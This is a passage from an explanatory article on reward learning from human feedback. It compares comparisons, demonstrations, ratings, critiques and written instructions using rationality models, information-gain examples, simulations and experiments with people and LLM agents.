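| Approval | Approve or disapprove | Approval: o. Disapproval: e, the output the person expected | exp(βr(o)) / [exp(βr(o)) + exp(βr(e))] |
| Language: remark m | Everything the person might have said | All the outputs that fit the remark, equally likely | exp(βR(m)) / Σ exp(βR(m′)), over all remarks m′, where R(m) is the average reward of the outputs that fit m |

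For approval feedback, Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. A thumbs down on a summary may therefore mean only that the user expected a better one. If users come to expect more as assistants improve, the same summary could get a thumbs up one year and a thumbs down the next.

For language, the choice set helps an observer avoid silly literal readings. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Similarly, a summary containing only the deadline would answer the tenant's complaint that the deadline was missing, but she would have asked for such a summary more directly if she had wanted one.

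The observer often has to guess the choice set, and a wrong guess can distort the result. Suppose the tenant adds the deadline to her summary and leaves the second sentence alone. If her choice set is every change she could have made, then she chose to keep the second sentence, and the developer should conclude that she likes it. But she may have left it alone because she was in a hurry. Jeon and colleagues also describe a more cautious reading, which treats the edit as if she had compared the two versions and preferred the edited one. The developer learns less this way but is less likely to draw a false conclusion.

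The model also covers people who give up. Jeon and colleagues apply it to switching off a robot, where a person chooses between pressing the off button and letting the robot carry on. A tenant who closes the window and reads the letter herself makes a similar choice.

### How much one answer tells

The formula gives the information gain from a single answer. Suppose a user has one of four goals, which the developer considers equally likely. Each goal gives a reward of 1 to its own option and 0 to everything else. Another 96 options earn a reward of 0 under every goal. The developer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty, because identifying one of four equally likely goals takes two yes-or-no answers.

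In a demonstration, the user picks from all 100 options. In a comparison, the developer offers two of the four good ones. The information gain is the average, over all goals and answers, of

log₂ [P(answer given the goal) / P(answer)]

At β = 10, exp(β) is about 22,026. The demonstrator therefore picks the right option with probability 22,026 / (22,026 + 99), or 99.6%, and the developer gains 1.99 of the 2 bits.

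The comparison gives only 0.50 bits, even though the user hardly ever makes a mistake. Half the time, her goal is one of the two options, and she picks it. Otherwise both options are worth nothing to her and she picks at random. If she picks A over B, the developer can rule out B as her goal, but can't tell whether she wanted A or something that wasn't offered.

At β = 1, exp(β) is only 2.72, so the demonstrator now picks the right option with probability 2.72 / (2.72 + 99), or 2.7%, and picks something useless 94% of the time. A user who compares two options still picks the right one 73% of the time when it is one of the two.

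| β | Chance that the demonstration is right | Gain from a demonstration | Gain from a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 3.5 | 25% | 0.40 bits | 0.40 bits |
| 10 | 99.6% | 1.99 bits | 0.50 bits |

The order reverses because the demonstrator can make 99 wrong choices, while someone comparing two options can make only one. A reliable person rules out a lot by choosing from a large set, but for an unreliable person each extra option is another possible mistake. Without the 96 useless options, a demonstration at β = 1 would give 0.17 bits, about twice as much as the comparison.

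The example probably exaggerates how badly people demonstrate. The tenant could type gibberish in her summary, but she isn't tempted to, so her real choice set is much smaller than everything she could type. The example also uses the same β for both formats, but people may be more or less reliable when they judge than when they write, and only experiments can measure that. Counting bits per answer also leaves out the extra time that a demonstration usually takes.

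### A few answers or unlimited answers

Jeon and colleagues also give an example in which one demonstration rules out more reward functions than one comparison. A robot crosses a room with a rug, and a person compares a path over the rug with a path around it. Both paths end at the goal, so choosing the path around the rug rules out the reward functions that favour walking on it but reveals nothing about the goal. If she demonstrates that path instead, she also rules out the reward functions under which reaching the goal is bad, because she could have stopped somewhere else.

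*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward function than demonstrations do, once a person has given every possible answer. This does not contradict the finding of Jeon and colleagues, who considered only one answer of each kind.

A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose a summary of the landlord's letter can include the deadline, the reason for the works, both or neither. Its reward is w₁ if it includes the deadline, plus w₂ if it includes the reason. The tenant likes both but cares more about the deadline. Each pair of weights gives a direction on a plane, and the developer starts with a full circle of possible directions.

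Suppose she compares a summary containing both facts with one containing only the deadline, and picks the one with both. Her choice shows that w₂ is positive, which leaves half of the circle. A demonstration that includes both facts is more informative because she could have written any of the other three versions. Both weights must therefore be positive, which leaves a quarter of the circle.

More demonstrations would add nothing, because she would write the same kind of summary every time. A second comparison, between a summary with only the deadline and one with only the reason, shows that w₁ is larger than w₂. Together, the two comparisons leave an eighth of the circle, which narrows down her wishes further than any number of demonstrations could.

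Larian and colleagues' proof works in a similar way. A perfect demonstration is equivalent to a batch of comparisons in which the best behaviour beats every alternative with the same starting point. The proof allows comparisons between any two behaviours, which include the whole batch as well as pairs of flawed behaviours and pairs with different starting points. Extra comparisons can only rule out reward functions. The result is strict only if at least one extra comparison has an answer that the demonstrations don't already imply, and Larian and colleagues assume that one does. They prove similar results for corrections and for emergency stops, where a person halts a robot partway.

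The proof also assumes that people make no mistakes and can give unlimited answers. When Larian and colleagues allowed only five answers of each kind in a small grid world, demonstrations left the least ambiguity and emergency stops left the most. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, in which an algorithm chose the questions, demonstrations worked better early on and comparisons worked better later, for fine-tuning.

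Which comparisons a developer asks for also matters. In another of Larian and colleagues' simulations, an agent had to avoid lava. When the researchers picked questions at random, the agent learned more from emergency stops than from comparisons. People hit the stop button just before the agent touched the lava, while two random paths rarely differed in whether they touched the lava.

### When leftover ambiguity matters

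Developers of language models get only part of the advantage in the proof. The starting point in the proof corresponds to the prompt, and annotators usually compare two answers to the same prompt. These comparisons can still show which of two flawed summaries is better, as in the example of the deadline and the reason. But if a developer added 5 points to the reward of every summary of the landlord's letter, and nothing to summaries of the tenant's gas bill, every comparison between two summaries of the same document would come out the same, and so would every demonstration. A higher score for a summary of the letter than for a summary of the bill therefore doesn't show that the summary of the letter is better.

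In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study the ambiguity about the reward function that remains even with infinite data. They group together all the reward functions that would produce the same feedback. The ambiguity is harmless if every function in the group leads to the same result in the task the developer cares about.

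A format can therefore be good enough for one purpose and not for another. The 5 extra points don't matter to an assistant choosing between summaries of one document, but they could mislead an assistant deciding which of two documents needs a better summary. The tenant's demonstration is enough if every summary has room for both the deadline and the reason, but if there is only room for one, the assistant has to know which she cares about more.

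Sometimes no format will help until people give feedback on different material. Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave ambiguity that only feedback in another environment can remove. For example, if none of the tenant's letters mentions money, neither comparisons nor demonstrations on those letters can show how much she cares about costs.

### No zero point in comparisons

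Even unlimited comparisons can't show whether any of the options are good. A person with β = 1 picks A over B 73% of the time whether their rewards are 5 and 4 or −3 and −4. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it.

An annotator who thinks both summaries are bad can't say so in an ordinary comparison. That matters when the assistant could do something else, such as ask the tenant a question or admit that it can't read the scan. A developer can add a "neither is acceptable" button, but then annotators are doing more than comparing two outputs.

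A rating can supply the missing reference point. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, treat a rating as a comparison between the output and an imaginary one that is neither good nor bad. For a simple thumb, the probability of approval is

P(thumbs up) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − t)))

where s is the output's score and t is the neutral level. The developer learns t from the data along with the scores, instead of assuming, say, that 4 out of 7 is neutral. This is close to the way Jeon and colleagues treat approval, except that they use the output that the user expected as the reference point. The two readings can disagree. A user with high expectations may give a thumbs down to a summary that she thinks is fairly good, and the thumb alone doesn't show which of the two she meant.

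### Strength of feeling and the use of scales

Ratings can also show how strongly people feel, which comparisons may lose. Suppose three people rate two summaries on a scale of 1 to 7.

| | Summary A | Summary B | Would pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 6 | 5 | A |
| Person 2 | 6 | 5 | A |
| Person 3 | 1 | 7 | B |
| Average rating | 4.3 | 5.7 | |

A wins by two to one if each person makes one careful comparison, but B wins easily if the developer averages the ratings. Perhaps the third person is a tenant who needs the deadline, which only B includes, and the other two slightly prefer A's style. In that case, a developer who relied on the comparisons would choose a summary that is useless to one reader in three and only slightly better for the others.

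But the ratings may also mislead. The third person may give a 7 to whatever she prefers and a 1 to whatever she doesn't, even when the difference is slight. A developer could correct for this by stretching each person's ratings to cover the same range. With only two ratings per person, everyone's favourite would then score 7 and the other summary 1, and A would win again. The correction removes differences in how strongly people feel as well as differences in how they use the scale. More ratings from each person would help show who uses extreme scores for everything.

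Ratings also have a maximum, so if a user gives 7 out of 7 to every summary she likes, a developer can't tell which she likes best. Fageot and colleagues suggest collecting both ratings and comparisons. In simulations where the order of the best items mattered most, they used ratings, which are easy to collect, to find the promising items and then compared those with one another. This worked better than either format alone.

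Comparisons can reveal strength of feeling if people make mistakes, because mistakes become rarer as the reward gap grows. If people never made any, they would pick the better option every time, and the developer would learn only the order. Suppose the ratings in the table are the three people's true rewards and each has β = 1. Over many repeated comparisons, the first two would pick A 73% of the time and the third would almost always pick B. A would win just under 49% of comparisons overall, so the third person's strong feeling would slightly outweigh the weak feelings of the other two.

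This method requires many judgements of the same pair or similar pairs. It also requires a separate estimate of β, because careful judges and strong preferences produce the same pattern of comparisons.

### Critiques and their interpreters

A critique can identify a fault directly, but only if a person or program works out which outputs would fix it. In the model, the grounding function does this. "You left out the deadline" is easy to interpret because a summary either mentions the deadline or doesn't. "The first sentence adds nothing" is harder, because the tenant may want a shorter summary or a different first sentence, or she may already know the reason for the works and not want to read it again.

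Misreading a user's statement can greatly reduce the information it provides. In the example with four goals, a user who states her goal provides all 2 bits if the interpreter always interprets her correctly. If it mistakes her goal for one of the other three 20% of the time, at random, the gain falls to 0.96 bits, which is still more than a comparison could provide. But an interpreter's errors are unlikely to be random. It might treat every complaint about clarity as a request for a longer answer, and more critiques wouldn't correct that.

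People also leave things out of their critiques. The tenant may not mention the summary's tone because she likes it, because she didn't notice it, or because she had only a minute to reply. Jeon and colleagues' formula accounts for what she could have said instead, but the developer has to decide which remarks she seriously considered.

### Separating wants from mistakes

The calculations so far assume that people's errors are random and that worse errors are less likely. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that without any such assumption, an observer cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make by looking at behaviour alone.

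They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns her wants into actions, including all of her biases. An observer sees only her policy π, which is what she does in each situation, and has to find a planner and a reward function for which

p(R) = π

Any reward function R fits her behaviour perfectly when paired with a planner that ignores R and always produces π.

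Suppose the tenant misses the deadline for objecting to the building works. The obvious explanation is that she wanted to object and forgot, but she may also want nothing and act from fixed habits, or she may have done exactly what she wanted. She might even have wanted the opposite of what she did, and have a planner that always picks the worst action for her purposes. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so watching her for longer wouldn't show which explanation is right.

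Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists often do, doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program for the tenant's policy needs only a few extra lines to become a program for any of the three strange explanations, so these are about as simple as an explanation can be. The sensible explanation also has to include details of her forgetfulness, such as which kinds of letter she forgets and how often, so its program is probably longer.

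The sensible explanation also has a reversed version, in which the tenant wants the opposite of everything she really wants and her planner pursues the opposite of the goals it is given. The two reversals cancel out, so this version fits her behaviour just as well, and it is almost exactly as simple.

The argument assumes that the planner can be any function and that the programming language is reasonable, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the strange ones. They point out that biases are intricate. For example, an irrelevant number can affect what people will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to infer what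 people want from their behaviour.

This evidence for the conjecture is fairly weak. It shows that the sensible explanation is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the shortest description of the behaviour. A person's wants and biases might be the most compact way to describe what she does, just as the laws of physics and some starting conditions might be the most compact way to describe events. The strange explanations would then be slightly longer, because each consists of a description of her behaviour plus a little extra. Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed explanation is longer than the sensible one by little more than two minus signs, which is too small a difference to rely on when the choice of programming language can also change the lengths.

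Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, looked for believable assumptions that were strong enough to avoid the problem. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, so they added either that she is close to optimal or that the observer knows what she wants in some of the tasks. In tests on simulated people with biases, learning the planner from data sometimes gave better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network they used to imitate planning introduced its own errors, which outweighed the benefit.

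Knowing someone's bias can help an observer infer her preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person stands near a hole with a reward on either side of her. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her behaviour doesn't show which one she prefers. An optimist heads for the larger reward despite the risk, so an observer who knows she is an optimist can tell from her move which one she prefers.

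Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge one another's mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions they didn't get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and think an AI system would need some too.

Developers who fit reward models already assume that β in the choice formula is positive. Without this assumption, they couldn't distinguish a person with β = 2 and rewards r from one with β = −2 and rewards −r, who tends to pick whatever she likes least, because the formula predicts the same behavior for both. This assumption is hard to object to, but a positive β on its own does not allow for systematic mistakes, such as a habit of picking longer answers.

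Asking people about their mistakes helps, but it also requires an assumption, because what people say is part of their behaviour. If the tenant says she forgot the deadline, a developer has to assume that she is sincere and remembers correctly. An observer who treats the missed deadline as her choice assumes roughly that she never forgets anything, which is harder to believe.

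## Experiments in which the true goal is known

An observer who already knows what a person wants can tell her wishes from her mistakes. Experimenters can gain this knowledge by choosing the goal themselves. They write down a reward function, collect feedback from simulated or real people who are trying to serve it, and give a learning algorithm only the feedback. They then compare the learned reward function with the original. Only this design measures the error in a learned goal directly, because ordinary feedback comes with no record of the true goal.

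One way to score the result is to check how closely the learned rewards match the true ones. Another is to let an agent pursue the learned goal and see how much true reward it misses, which researchers call regret:

Regret = 1 − (R_learned − R_random) / (R_best − R_random)

Suppose the best possible agent earns 100 points on the true goal, an agent acting at random earns 20, and an agent pursuing the learned goal earns 80. The last agent beats random by 60 points out of a possible 80, so its regret is 1 − 60/80, or 0.25. Regret doesn't count errors that leave behaviour unchanged, such as a learned goal that gives every option 5 extra points.

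### What a wrong β does

Researchers had usually given every format the same rationality coefficient, often 1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested whether measuring the coefficient would help. Simulated people guided an agent across a grid of 100 squares in four colours, where each colour carried a reward. They gave demonstrations by steering the agent, comparisons by choosing between two routes, and emergency stops by marking the point on a planned route where the agent should halt.

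In a calibration phase, the simulated person gave five answers for each of four known goals, and the researchers chose the β that made those 20 answers most probable. The person then gave five answers for a goal that the algorithm had to learn. When the feedback was very unreliable, the fitted β led to much lower regret than β = 1 and did about as well as the true value.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a developer thinks the tenant is equally likely to care or not care about deadlines. If she cares, a summary with the deadline is worth 1 more to her than one without it. If she doesn't, she picks at random. The tenant judges four pairs and picks the summary with the deadline three times, which is about what a person who cares would do at β = 1.

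| Assumed β | Odds that she cares about deadlines |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 to 1 in favour |
| 1 | 1.7 to 1 in favour |
| 5 | 9.5 to 1 against |

A developer who assumes β = 5 expects a person who cared to pick the wrong summary less than 1% of the time, and so treats one mistake as stronger evidence than three correct picks. A developer who assumes 0.2 learns little but still leans toward the right conclusion. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the probability of a mistaken answer under the true goal falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person never makes mistakes, the true goal remains among the best explanations at any assumed β. They therefore advise guessing low when β is hard to measure.

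A low guess for β is less safe when the algorithm also chooses the feedback format. In one simulation, the true β was 10 for comparisons, 1 for stops and 0.1 for demonstrations. Using these values to choose the questions made a large difference, because assuming 1 for every format gave the algorithm no basis for favouring comparisons.

When all three formats had the same β, demonstrations were the most informative if β was high and comparisons if it was low, as in the earlier example with 100 options. Ghosal and colleagues give another reason why comparisons can be more informative. People giving demonstrations often choose something safe that is fairly good under their goal but reveals little about it. A tenant who writes her own summary will probably write an ordinary one, whereas her choice between a very blunt summary and a very polite one reveals more about the tone she likes. If tone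 is the developer's only unknown, the comparison is more informative at any β, but it may not be when there are many unknowns.

### Simulated people with biases

Because β describes only random error, Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with three biases. Short-sighted people gave too little weight to later rewards, others gave too much to the most intense moment of a route, and optimists overestimated the chance of a good outcome. The algorithm did not model these biases and could only adjust β.

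Adjusting β helped with the first two biases but not with optimism. For demonstrations from people who were both short-sighted and drawn to intense moments, regret was 0.37 with β = 1 and 0.11 with a fitted β. An algorithm with a perfect model of both biases reached 0.05, which was within the margin of error of the fitted result.

Calibration works only if the β that fits one goal also fits the next. The fitted β hardly changed between goals for short-sighted people, but it varied for optimists. Strong optimists also behaved unlike someone pursuing any of the goals with random errors. For extremely short-sighted people, the fitted β was stable, but almost every goal explained their behaviour equally well, so the algorithm could not identify the right one.

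A bias can affect one feedback format but not another. A person who misjudges how the agent will move will plan bad demonstrations, but can still compare two finished routes correctly. Someone who overestimates how much will fit into two sentences may write a poor summary but still recognise a good one.

### Seven people with difficult controls

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people. Each participant saw five goals in turn, displayed as the points for each colour, and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each goal. To make demonstrating hard, the researchers had the agent take six steps a second and keep sliding in its last direction unless the participant pressed a key. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how many steps each route spent on each colour.

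The researchers tested each goal with a β fitted to the participant's answers for the other four. Fitting β improved what the algorithm learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly. It especially helped when the algorithm could choose between the two formats (p = 0.0001).

These p-values probably make the evidence look stronger than it is, since the 35 results came from only seven people. Everyone also did the demonstrations first, so they had more practice by the time they made the comparisons. The study is good evidence that the same people can be much more reliable in one format than in another. But because the controls were so awkward, it provides little evidence about whether people are generally better at comparing than at demonstrating.

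### Six formats in ten environments

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared more formats on a larger scale, but without real people. Six of their ten environments involved simulated bodies learning to move, three involved driving, and one involved a robot arm sweeping an object into place. For most formats, they produced feedback on 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps each.

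| Format | How the simulation produced it |
|---|---|
| Rating | It divided the range of total rewards into ten equal bands and scored each segment from 1 to 10 |
| Comparison | It picked the segment with the higher reward and left out near ties |
| Demonstration | It took the best attempt by a group of expert agents |
| Correction | It paired an expert attempt with the weaker segment it improved on |
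| Description | It gave the average reward for a cluster of similar situations and actions |
| Descriptive comparison | It picked the cluster with the higher average reward |

They trained a reward model on each kind of feedback, trained a new agent on each reward model, and measured the agent's true reward. With error-free feedback, some formats produced agents as good as the experts in three environments. In others, including the simulated swimmer and the four-legged "ant", the agents did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. The two descriptive formats generally worked best, but demonstrations worked best for the swimmer. Other formats matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the environments.

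The success of descriptions is weak evidence that written critiques would work. The 10,000 clusters covered up to 500,000 steps, so each description gave the exact average reward of about 50 similar steps. Together the descriptions came close to a table of the true reward function, whereas a rating gave one score for a whole segment. No annotator could supply such averages, and a critique such as "the first sentence adds nothing" contains no number. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect in practice.

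They then added random errors to each format, keeping the size of the errors roughly comparable across formats. Descriptions held up best. Reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward, while models trained on demonstrations had a low correlation from the start and changed less. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final agent, especially with corrections. The researchers suspect that noise kept the reward model from relying too much on tiny differences between similar segments.

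With less feedback, comparisons held up relatively well, while ratings and descriptions became noticeably worse. However, the rating bands and clusters were calculated from the full dataset, so this test doesn't quite match a project that collects only a little feedback.

A reward model's correlation with the true reward did not reliably predict the agent's performance. For the simulated humanoid, agents came close to expert level with reward models that correlated poorly with the true reward, especially those trained on demonstrations. For the ant, the correlation was high but the agents' performance was disappointing. A developer who checks a reward model only against held-out judgements could therefore choose the wrong format.

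Metz and colleagues also averaged the reward models from all six formats. For the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, the average matched the best single format. For the walker, it did no better than a typical single format, and sometimes worse. In smaller trials with the half-cheetah, every pair of formats that left out corrections did better than either format alone. Corrections had performed worst alone and seemed to worsen the mixtures that included them. Adding a format therefore does not always help, even when all the feedback comes from the same true goal.

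### Whether demonstrations should come first

Developers who combine formats must also choose an order. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), Bıyık, Losey and colleagues argue for collecting demonstrations before comparisons. They prove that this order gives at least as much information as the reverse, provided the algorithm chooses the most informative comparisons it can.

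Suppose a developer doesn't know whether the tenant likes a formal tone, or whether she would leave out the reason for the works to save space. A summary she writes herself shows which tone she likes, but it has room for everything, so it doesn't show whether she would leave out the reason. If the developer sees this demonstration first, the comparison can ask about the reason, and the developer learns both things. If the comparison comes first, the developer might ask about tone, and the demonstration would then repeat the answer. The order matters because the developer can adapt the comparison to what is already known, while the demonstration contains the same information whenever it arrives.

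In simulations, one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons taught the goal as well as 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task. For a robot arm, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, though still better than none. Bıyık and colleagues tested the order itself and found that putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better. The simulated demonstration was the best of 500,000 possible movements, so this test did not involve a clumsy demonstrator.

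They also asked 15 people to train a real robot arm to reach a target while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations, and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Participants thought the robot did the task better when trained with the combination, and preferred that method for future use. They did not find it significantly easier (p = 0.297), and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question.

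The researchers had chosen these quantities because a simulated person learned about equally well with both. With real people the mixture did better, probably in part because many struggled to steer the arm. The simulation seems to have overestimated human demonstrations. The study supports mixing the formats but doesn't test their order, since neither group gave comparisons first.

Ghosal and colleagues object to "demonstrations first" as a general rule, because people who demonstrate badly may be more informative when they compare. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the developer will collect both formats and knows how reliable the demonstrations are. A developer who can collect only a few answers may do better to skip the demonstrations. If she collects poor demonstrations and assumes too high a β, they could also give her a wrong initial estimate that the later comparisons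 have to correct. The rule is sensible for people who demonstrate well, and a developer can check whether they do with a small calibration test.

### Choosing the questions

Bıyık and colleagues also found that a popular method for choosing comparisons gave its highest possible score to a pair of identical options, because it favored questions with unpredictable answers. They replaced it with a method that also accounts for whether the person can answer confidently. Participants found the new questions easier, and the simulated learners needed fewer of them.

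*CRED* (2026) reports a large effect of this kind with real people. Participants compared robot movements, following instructions that defined the true goal. In a tabletop task, the median correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.97 with the paper's method, against 0.75 and 0.51 with two alternatives that also used comparisons.

Simulations by Larian and colleagues suggest that good questions can make the choice of format less important. When their algorithm chose both the environments and the questions, all four formats led to zero regret in new grid worlds. With the same number of randomly chosen questions, regret was substantially higher for every format. The algorithm had an unrealistic advantage, however, because it was given the true goal that the questions were meant to teach.

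### Real people and assigned goals

Simulated annotators have only the faults that researchers give them. They don't get tired, develop a habit of picking longer answers, or realise halfway through that they want something else. Metz and colleagues simulated comparison errors that were most likely when two segments were almost equally good, and they acknowledge that this may underestimate slips and misunderstandings. Researchers can use a simulation to estimate how much damage a bias would do, but they have to observe people to find out whether people have that bias.

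There are too few tests with real people. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites a review in which fewer than half of the algorithms for learning from comparisons had been tested with people other than their authors. Recent studies with real people tend to use a single feedback format. *CRED* used comparisons, and *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) used demonstrations, varying whether participants first saw the robot's current behaviour or an explanation.

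Kharyal and colleagues collected ratings from eight people. Each rated 100 segments of robot movement in one or both of two tasks, and could choose how many points the scale had. They used between 4 and 12 points, and often gave different ratings to movements with nearly the same true reward. Even so, agents trained on these ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones. It probably helped that the method uses the order of the ratings and ignores the distances between them.

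The study also shows a problem with the known-goal design. If a person rates one movement above another that earns the same reward, she may have made a mistake, or she may prefer how the first one looks. Kharyal and colleagues suggest that such ratings can capture preferences that the official reward leaves out, but an experimenter who scores ratings against that reward has to count them as errors.

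Assigning people a goal avoids some of this ambiguity, but their answers are then no longer evidence of what they want. The participants in Ghosal's study could multiply the steps on each colour by that colour's points and pick the route with the higher total. They were paid $20 an hour and had no reason of their own to care about blue squares. Their answers were more like the work of annotators who apply a company's guidelines, and were neither stated nor revealed preferences as those terms are defined for surveys and purchases.

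Known-goal experiments can measure how well people express a goal in each format, but they leave out deciding what the goal is. A tenant who has to decide how much the reason for the works matters to her is likely to be less consistent than someone who can read its value off a screen. If so, a β measured with assigned goals will be too high for feedback about her own wishes, and overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it.

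## People who both describe their preferences and choose

When people pursue their own wishes rather than an experimenter's goal, researchers have no right answer to score them against, so they usually use later choices as a substitute. They ask someone to describe what she wants, watch her choose, and check whether her description or her earlier choices better predict what she chooses next.

### An instruction against thirteen choices

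Ellis and Huang ran this test in their lottery experiment, with money at stake. Their 267 subjects, all US adults, first chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, with summary figures such as the average payment shown beside each lottery. They next wrote an instruction for their AI agent. They had to spend at least a minute on it and could look back at their choices as they wrote. The researchers excluded 23 people who had pasted in text, in case they had not written it themselves. Subjects then chose between lotteries in 13 new pairs, not knowing that these choices would serve as the test.

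For each subject, the researchers set up two agents that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One agent saw the 13 choices and the other saw the instruction, and both then made the 13 new decisions. Since an agent's decision could determine the bonus, a subject who wrote a vague instruction might end up with a lottery she didn't want.

| What the AI knew about the subject | New choices it predicted |
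|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Her choices in two easy pairs | 68% |
| Her written instruction | 71% |
| An AI-written description of her 13 choices | 73% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |

In an easy pair, one lottery is clearly better or pays much more on average, so a choice between them reveals little about the person. Two choices from the harder pairs were enough to match the instruction. Claude also seems to have made good use of the full set of 13 choices. It predicted 74% of new choices, while a standard economic model that Ellis and Huang fitted to each subject's 13 choices predicted 75%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

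Choices had a statistically clear but small advantage over instructions. The difference was three percentage points, or less than half a question out of 13, and the instruction alone provided two-thirds of the improvement over knowing nothing. The agent with the choices did better on every kind of pair. Even on the easy pairs, it was right 99% of the time, compared with 95% for the agent with the instruction, perhaps because some subjects wrote a simple rule that gave the wrong answer when Claude applied it literally.

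### Why the instructions fell short

The AI-written descriptions show that language was not the main obstacle. Claude wrote them from the same 13 choices, with the same directions subjects had received, and they were nearly as useful as the choices. They were also much longer, averaging 1,546 characters against 239 for the subjects' descriptions. Subjects used "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude did, while Claude used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as subjects did.

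Ellis and Huang conclude that people have trouble putting their preferences into words. That is plausible, but subjects may also have made little effort, or not known what rule they were following. Their other evidence is weaker, because although the two agents' scores tended to be closer when a subject's instruction resembled Claude's description, resemblance explained only about 1% of the variation. Some AI models are also poor at describing people's preferences. When the researchers repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 71% of its predictions were correct using its own descriptions of subjects' choices, no better than using the subjects' instructions, compared with 74% using Claude's descriptions.

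Choices worked better for 46% of subjects and instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. The subjects who gained most from choices often departed from expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk. For example, a subject might prefer $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $45, but prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so the theory implies that she should choose the same prize both times.

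Subjects had four opportunities to show patterns of this kind. Each pattern a subject showed lowered the instruction agent's accuracy by 4.1 points and the choice agent's by 2.6. Among the quarter of subjects who showed none, the two agents did about equally well. Ellis and Huang suggest that someone who follows the theory only has to describe how she values money, while someone who departs from it must also describe how she treats probabilities. Her choices reflect both without her describing either.

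Before the second set of lotteries, subjects decided which of the two agents to trust. Excluding ties, 56% picked the one that went on to do better, which is not clearly different from chance (p = 0.133). Most chose the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so their mistakes came from wrong expectations. Subjects who trusted the agent based on their instruction expected it to do better, but on average it did worse. Those who trusted the agent based on their choices were right on average, but greatly overestimated the difference.

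The subjects had little basis for choosing, because neither agent had yet made a decision for them. The test was also harsh, because luck often determines which of two similar agents scores higher on 13 questions. Even a subject who knew each agent's overall accuracy would often have picked the one that scored lower.

People who want the same thing also differ in how well they instruct an AI to get it. Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions*, asked participants to write a negotiating playbook for AI agents that would buy and sell a used Toyota. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each pair of agents had $4,000 to divide. Participants earned a larger bonus if their agent won a larger share, and they could test their instructions in simulated negotiations as often as they liked.

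The AI agents' results varied at least as much as those of people negotiating with one another. Differences in the text of the instructions accounted for 63% of the variation. Participants' measured characteristics, such as demographics and personality, accounted for about 17%, although the agents had no information about who wrote their instructions. According to Bronevetsky's 2026 notes on a talk by Imas, the gap between men and women in the human negotiations was reversed in the AI negotiations, and changing the AI model made little difference.

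Imas and colleagues call the skill of instructing an AI "machine fluency". Differences in this skill could systematically distort feedback, since a developer who took every instruction as an accurate statement of what the writer wanted would conclude that people who write weak instructions want less money. But the experiment measures more than the ability to state a preference, because someone who can explain that she wants the best price may still not know how to haggle.

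### When the choices and the instruction disagree

The two agents in the lottery experiment made different predictions in 25% of cases. Ellis and Huang gave a third agent both the choices and the instruction, and looked at which it followed when they conflicted. Claude followed the instruction in 67% of conflicts, and GPT-5.4 followed it in 49% of its own conflicts.

Each decision had only two options, so whenever the first two agents disagreed, one of them was right. Given their overall scores, the agent with the choices must have been right in about 56% of these cases. Claude therefore leaned towards the source that was slightly more often wrong.

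Ellis and Huang link this to how the companies train their models. Anthropic trains Claude partly on written principles, while OpenAI relies on human feedback. But the two models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI used human feedback in InstructGPT to make a model follow instructions. Whatever the cause, a developer who gives an assistant a user's written profile and history should check which one it follows.

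### A yardstick made of similar choices

The experiment favoured choices because the agents had to predict other, very similar choices. In two of the new pairs, the researchers multiplied the prizes by ten, and in most of the others they changed the numbers or probabilities. An agent that had seen a subject take the safer lottery could often predict the new choice by analogy. If the test had been to choose an insurance policy, an instruction such as "avoid any real chance of a loss" might have been more useful than 13 choices between lotteries.

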